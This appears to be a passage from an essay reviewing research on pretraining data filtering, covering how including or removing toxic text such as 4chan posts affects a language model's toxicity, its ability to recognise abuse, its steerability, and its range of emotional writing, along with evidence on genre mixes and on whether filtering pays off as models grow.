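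Models also pick up more from characters who resemble the role they are playing. When helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal quirks, the assistant adopted the helpful character's quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. When a prompt made the assistant dismissive, the preference reversed. A fine-tuned base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, mostly followed the same pattern when example dialogues established its role. Stories about composed, helpful people might therefore make an assistant calmer but have little effect when the same model continues an angry diary.

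A text can promote a warm attitude without being warm in tone. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses 2,500 synthetic documents to link compassion for sentient beings with the identity of a helpful assistant. The documents describe how approaches that take welfare into account lead to greater efficiency, innovation and sustainability, but never tell the reader to care about animals. Their language is closer to that of a business report than to tenderness. The calm replies that nearly ended Gemma's distress in the work of Soligo and colleagues did model a tone directly, but they were post-training data.

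The models from *Alignment Pretraining* are public, so anyone could give them the continuation test suggested earlier for the FineWeb models. The four versions would probably differ little, since documents about AI conduct rarely resemble diaries or complaints. A proper test requires training new models, some with stories of composure and others with equally kind stories with no mention of feelings. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models from scratch at about $35,000.

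## What filtering costs in recognition, control and general ability

Filtering hostile text out of pretraining data makes a base model write less of it, but Longpre and colleagues found that it also makes the model slightly worse at recognising toxic text. Hostility may also be harder to suppress in post-training if the model has seen little of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text to a model's training data.

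### Entangled concepts

A language model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Let $v_i$ be the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1. Li and colleagues define the concept's entanglement as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's. At 0 the concept is independent of all the others, and at 1 it shares a direction with one of them. The absolute value is there because exactly opposite directions are tied together too.

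High entanglement makes a concept hard to control. Suppose the directions for toxicity and informality had a cosine similarity of 0.8. Pushing the activations ten units away from toxicity would also push them eight units away from informality, so the model would become more formal as well as less toxic.

Li and colleagues first used a toy model with only four dimensions. Its training text came from three artificial sources, each producing four distinct sequences, so the model had to fit 12 directions into four dimensions. No arrangement of those directions can keep every entanglement below 0.43. The researchers varied how much text one source supplied and trained the model ten times on each mixture. When that source was rare, its sequences were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8. The extra data therefore removed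 the disadvantage of being rare but did not make the concept unusually easy to separate.

### Adding 4chan to C4

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained models with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo design on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens. They added posts from the forum 4chan in proportions from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models on each mixture. Because the amount of C4 stayed the same, a shortage of clean text can't explain the results.

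Including 4chan data in pretraining improved recognition of toxicity. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head, one of the many small units that combine information from earlier tokens, to separate toxic from harmless statements. Average accuracy was only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher with 25% 4chan data than with none, but more heads reached high accuracy. The high-accuracy heads matter most for steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it writes. The researchers steered the 30 best heads away from toxicity at three strengths. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful text, fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

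The table compares models trained on no 4chan text with models trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is Perspective's score, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, 0% | RTP, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
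|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

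Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic in every case where both received the same treatment.

The steering results somewhat overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because the same steering strength degraded it more. Strong steering raised its perplexity by 84%, compared with 32% for the clean model. It is fairer to compare settings with similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still does much better, since weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and at a much lower loss. On RTP, medium steering of the 4chan model (toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85) worked about as well as strong steering of the clean one (13.3 at 2.88). The preference training result is the most convincing, because the two models' losses are nearly equal and toxicity fell much further in the 4chan model on both sets of prompts.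 Preference training is also closer to what developers do in practice.

Steered models were least toxic at about 10% 4chan. With more, their toxicity rose but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Preference training did about equally well at 10% and 15% and worse at 20%. Recognition kept improving up to 25%. General knowledge barely changed. Accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan to 32.8% at 20% and fell back to 31.4% at 25%. Li and colleagues don't recommend 10% as a general rule, and the best proportion could be different for a larger model with far more data.

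They also attacked the models with 200 automatically generated prompts meant to force harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

### Learning to recognise abuse without writing it

4chan differs from C4 in slang and subject matter as well as hostility, so the better recognition might come from exposure to casual writing of any kind. A test in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) helps to rule this out. The researchers replaced about 5% of the last 4 billion training tokens of an almost finished OLMo 1B model with text from Reddit posts that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. A version given only the harmless sentences from these posts recognised toxic comments no better than the original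 model. A version given the full posts recognised toxic comments better but also wrote more toxic text.

Wang and colleagues then separated the two effects by changing the training objective. Normally a model learns to predict every token. Here a classifier flagged toxic sentences, and the model learned to predict only the tokens outside them:

$$L = -\sum_{i\ \text{not flagged}} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

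The flagged sentences stay in the context $x_{<i}$, so the model still has to interpret an insult to predict the reply to it, but it isn't trained to produce the insult. This masking gave better recognition than ordinary training on the toxic posts, with little or no increase in toxic output. The advantage remained after fine-tuning on example answers.

A harsher variant penalised the model for assigning high probability to the most toxic tokens. It also worked, but perplexity on harmless Reddit posts was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for masking. The penalty seems to make the model slightly worse at predicting casual writing in general.

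Masking would be a poor way to preserve emotional range. A model trained this way on furious letters might understand them well and answer them sensibly, but it would get no more practice in writing them than if they had been filtered out.

### Would anger or grief behave like toxicity?

Li and colleagues measured only toxicity, so extending their findings to emotions is conjecture. The extension is most plausible for obscene or abusive anger, which filters can make rare, because the toy experiment concerns concepts that are rare in the training text. Grief, tenderness and ordinary irritation should remain common after most filtering, so their representations would not have the handicap that extra data removes.

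The entanglement measure is also a poor fit for emotions. The directions for *furious* and *enraged* should be close together because the emotions are similar, and more data on both probably wouldn't separate them. Hostile emotions were each other's nearest neighbours on Hollowell's map of base Gemma, and a high entanglement score among them would be a sign of a good representation.

Developers may be able to control a model's behaviour in an area without first training it on that area. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed individual medical tokens from the training data. This reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to related knowledge of biology, and the researchers could still align the filtered models in the medical domain. The result doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues, because medicine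 is a subject and not a tone, but it shows that their finding may not hold for everything a filter removes.

### Models trained on one kind of text

Quality filters change the mix of genres as well as the amount of abusive text. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) measured what each genre contributes. (They use "register" to mean genre, such as review or recipe, rather than emotional tone.) They used a classifier to sort a lightly cleaned web corpus by genre, trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model on each genre for 100 billion tokens, and averaged each model's scores on nine multiple-choice benchmarks.

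| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5 |
| Whole corpus | 45.7 |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2 |
| Opinion | 44.7 |
| How-to instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative | 44.1 |
| Informational pages | 43.7 |
| Forum discussions | 43.1 |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2 |
| News only | 41.8 |
| Advertising and commercial pages | 39.3 |
| Machine translation | 37.4 |
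| Songs and poems | 35.8 |

Opinion, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, came fourth, level with how-to instructions and ahead of informational pages. A model trained on equal parts of the combined type, how-to instructions and descriptions scored 46.6, and adding opinion as a fourth equal part raised this to 47.5, the best result in the study. Adding narrative as a fifth part lowered it to 47.2, and adding forum discussions lowered it to 46.4. Each addition shrank the share of everything else, so forum text may have been less useful than the text it displaced. With one model per mixture, differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

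The narrative result is weaker evidence about stories than it seems, because news makes up roughly three-quarters of the narrative text in this corpus. The model trained on news alone scored 2.3 points lower than the one trained on all narrative, so the remaining quarter, which includes personal blogs, may have been quite good training text.

None of the nine benchmarks measures emotional skill. The nearest is SIQA, a test of social situations that the phi-1.5 researchers also used. The narrative and opinion models were among the better ones on it, but no model gained more than about 3 points during training, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. The model trained on songs and poems did badly on every benchmark, but Myntti and colleagues point out that the benchmarks don't test poetry writing.

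### What filtering gains for a fixed budget

The usual argument for filtering is that even a large developer can train on only a limited number of tokens, so it makes sense to choose useful ones. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, trained more than 500 models to measure the gain. Their method ranks web pages by similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks and keeps the top 10% of tokens. Models trained on the selected text needed about a fifth of the computation to match models trained on text that had received only basic cleaning. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that a different filter beat random selection on eight common tests when both supplied 172 billion tokens.

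Filtering helps some abilities more than others. Mizrahi and colleagues' filter reduced the computation needed by a factor of 10.4 on a set of easy science questions, but by a factor of only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. They suggest that filtering works best when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in certain documents. Understanding people probably depends on many kinds of text, so it may be one of the abilities that benefit least.

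The DCLM classifier shows the same pattern. In 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, it raised the MMLU score from 54.6% to 63.1%, but the score on HellaSwag, which uses everyday scenes, barely changed (60.5% without the filter and 60.4% with it). Choosing text for particular tests can also lower scores on others. The models that Mizrahi and colleagues optimised for ten benchmarks scored 44.2 on a separate set of 39, compared with 46.3 for the DCLM models.

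A developer might hope to protect emotional writing by adding diaries and letters to the examples of good text. Work by Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, suggests that this could partly fail. A reference-corpus classifier ranks pages by the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

so a page can be typical of the reference text and still rank low if it is also typical of the web. The researchers split a reference corpus into ten groups by score and trained small models with stricter and stricter filters. The models became better at predicting the top-scoring group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. A diary that reads like an ordinary blog would probably fall into the bottom group, and the filter would then discard the pages that resemble it most.

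### When the unfiltered web wins

The budget argument weakens as computing power grows, because a developer who can train on everything has less reason to leave any text out. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) considered the extreme case of using no filter at all. They drew a random pool of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it. The loosest kept half of the tokens, and the strictest, the full DCLM pipeline, kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped, and compared the lowest loss achieved with each.

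The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the raw pool, however long it trained. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the raw pool eventually overtook those trained on all five filtered versions, even though the loss was averaged over C4, FineWeb-Edu and synthetic textbooks, which are all clean or educational text. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, which might have made the comparison unfair, so the researchers repeated it with 100 million filtered tokens. Training on the raw pool still gave better results once the model was large enough and had trained for long enough.

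The larger the pool of raw data, the more training a model needs before unfiltered data gives better results than filtered data. A 1-billion-parameter model had to go through a raw pool of 670 million tokens about once to do better than it did with RefinedWeb, a common filter. It needed about three passes through a pool of 2 billion tokens and about ten through a pool of 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extrapolating from models of up to 7 billion parameters, Mohri and colleagues project that training on an entire crawl of 240 trillion tokens would beat RefinedWeb at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite and ten times one forecast for 2030.

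Other evidence on scale is mixed. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best share of text to keep rose from 3% at $10^{20}$ operations to 30% at $10^{23}$. If their formula held at larger scales, the best share would reach 100% at about $4 \times 10^{25}$, far below $10^{30}$. But their pool had already gone through basic cleaning, and they assumed an unlimited supply of text, so the two projections aren't directly comparable. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend with scale and suspect that the earlier trend depends on extrapolation.

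Mohri and colleagues explain their result partly with a simple mathematical model, in which a network learns several unrelated tasks at once. If the network has the capacity to learn $r$ patterns and the data contains more, its extra error is

$$\sum_{j>r} \sigma_j^2,$$

where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the strengths of the patterns in descending order. A large network learns all of them, so junk costs it nothing. A small one drops the weakest patterns, and rarity makes a pattern weak. If language models behave similarly, a small model might fail to learn a rare way of grieving even when the text is in its training data.

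Filtering can still help a large model if it keeps correct continuations of a passage at a higher rate than wrong ones, by the keep-rate arithmetic of the first section. Mohri and colleagues have facts in mind, such as the capital of France, but the rule also applies to tone. In an invented example, the true continuation of a complaint is angry, and 60% of similar complaints continue angrily. If the filter keeps 20% of the angry ones and 50% of the calm ones, the probability of an angry continuation falls from 60% to 37.5%, which makes the model worse at predicting what people write in that passage.

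The experiments didn't cover post-training, synthetic data or models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, and they didn't test toxic output or emotion. A model that predicts textbooks better after training on the raw web may also write more pornography and abuse.

### Emotional tests that nobody has run

No published study seems to have tested empathy, emotion recognition or fiction writing in generative models that differ only in a data filter. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) comes closest. It compares two BERT models, each trained on 2 billion words to fill in missing words. The one trained on fiction was better at predicting words such as "you" and "could", and words about people's identity, even in Wikipedia articles. Models evidently learn something about people from fiction that they learn less well from encyclopedias, but predicting pronouns is a very different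 skill from comforting someone.

Applying the story test of Li, Zhu and colleagues to models with different filters would fill much of the gap. Besides the *New Yorker* stories, the test includes 230 stories that recruited writers wrote from prompts and 100 from a public website, so researchers could check whether a filter affects polished and amateur fiction differently.

### When filtering is worth its cost

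Removing abusive text makes the most sense for a small base model that people will use without further training. Such a model has little capacity to spare, its developer has a limited budget, and no later stage will correct its hostility. Judging by Li and colleagues' experiment, leaving 10% 4chan text in such a model's training data would raise its toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) by almost half. Filtering makes the model worse at recognizing abuse, but this loss is small by comparison unless the model will be used to moderate forums.

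Filtering is harder to justify for a large model that will go through post-training. Some abusive text in pretraining may make post-training more effective, although the evidence comes from models with only 1 billion parameters. Developers can also get much of the desired behaviour by adding text to the training data. Tice and colleagues concluded that the small further gain from filtering did not justify its complexity or the risk of losing useful data.

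Selecting text for educational value is a separate decision from filtering out toxicity, and a developer who wants emotional range has more reason to hesitate over it. It removes far more text than a toxicity filter does, most of it harmless, and mainly improves scores on knowledge tests. A milder threshold, or a mixture that keeps opinion pieces, would lower those scores somewhat but preserve more text in which people show how they feel.
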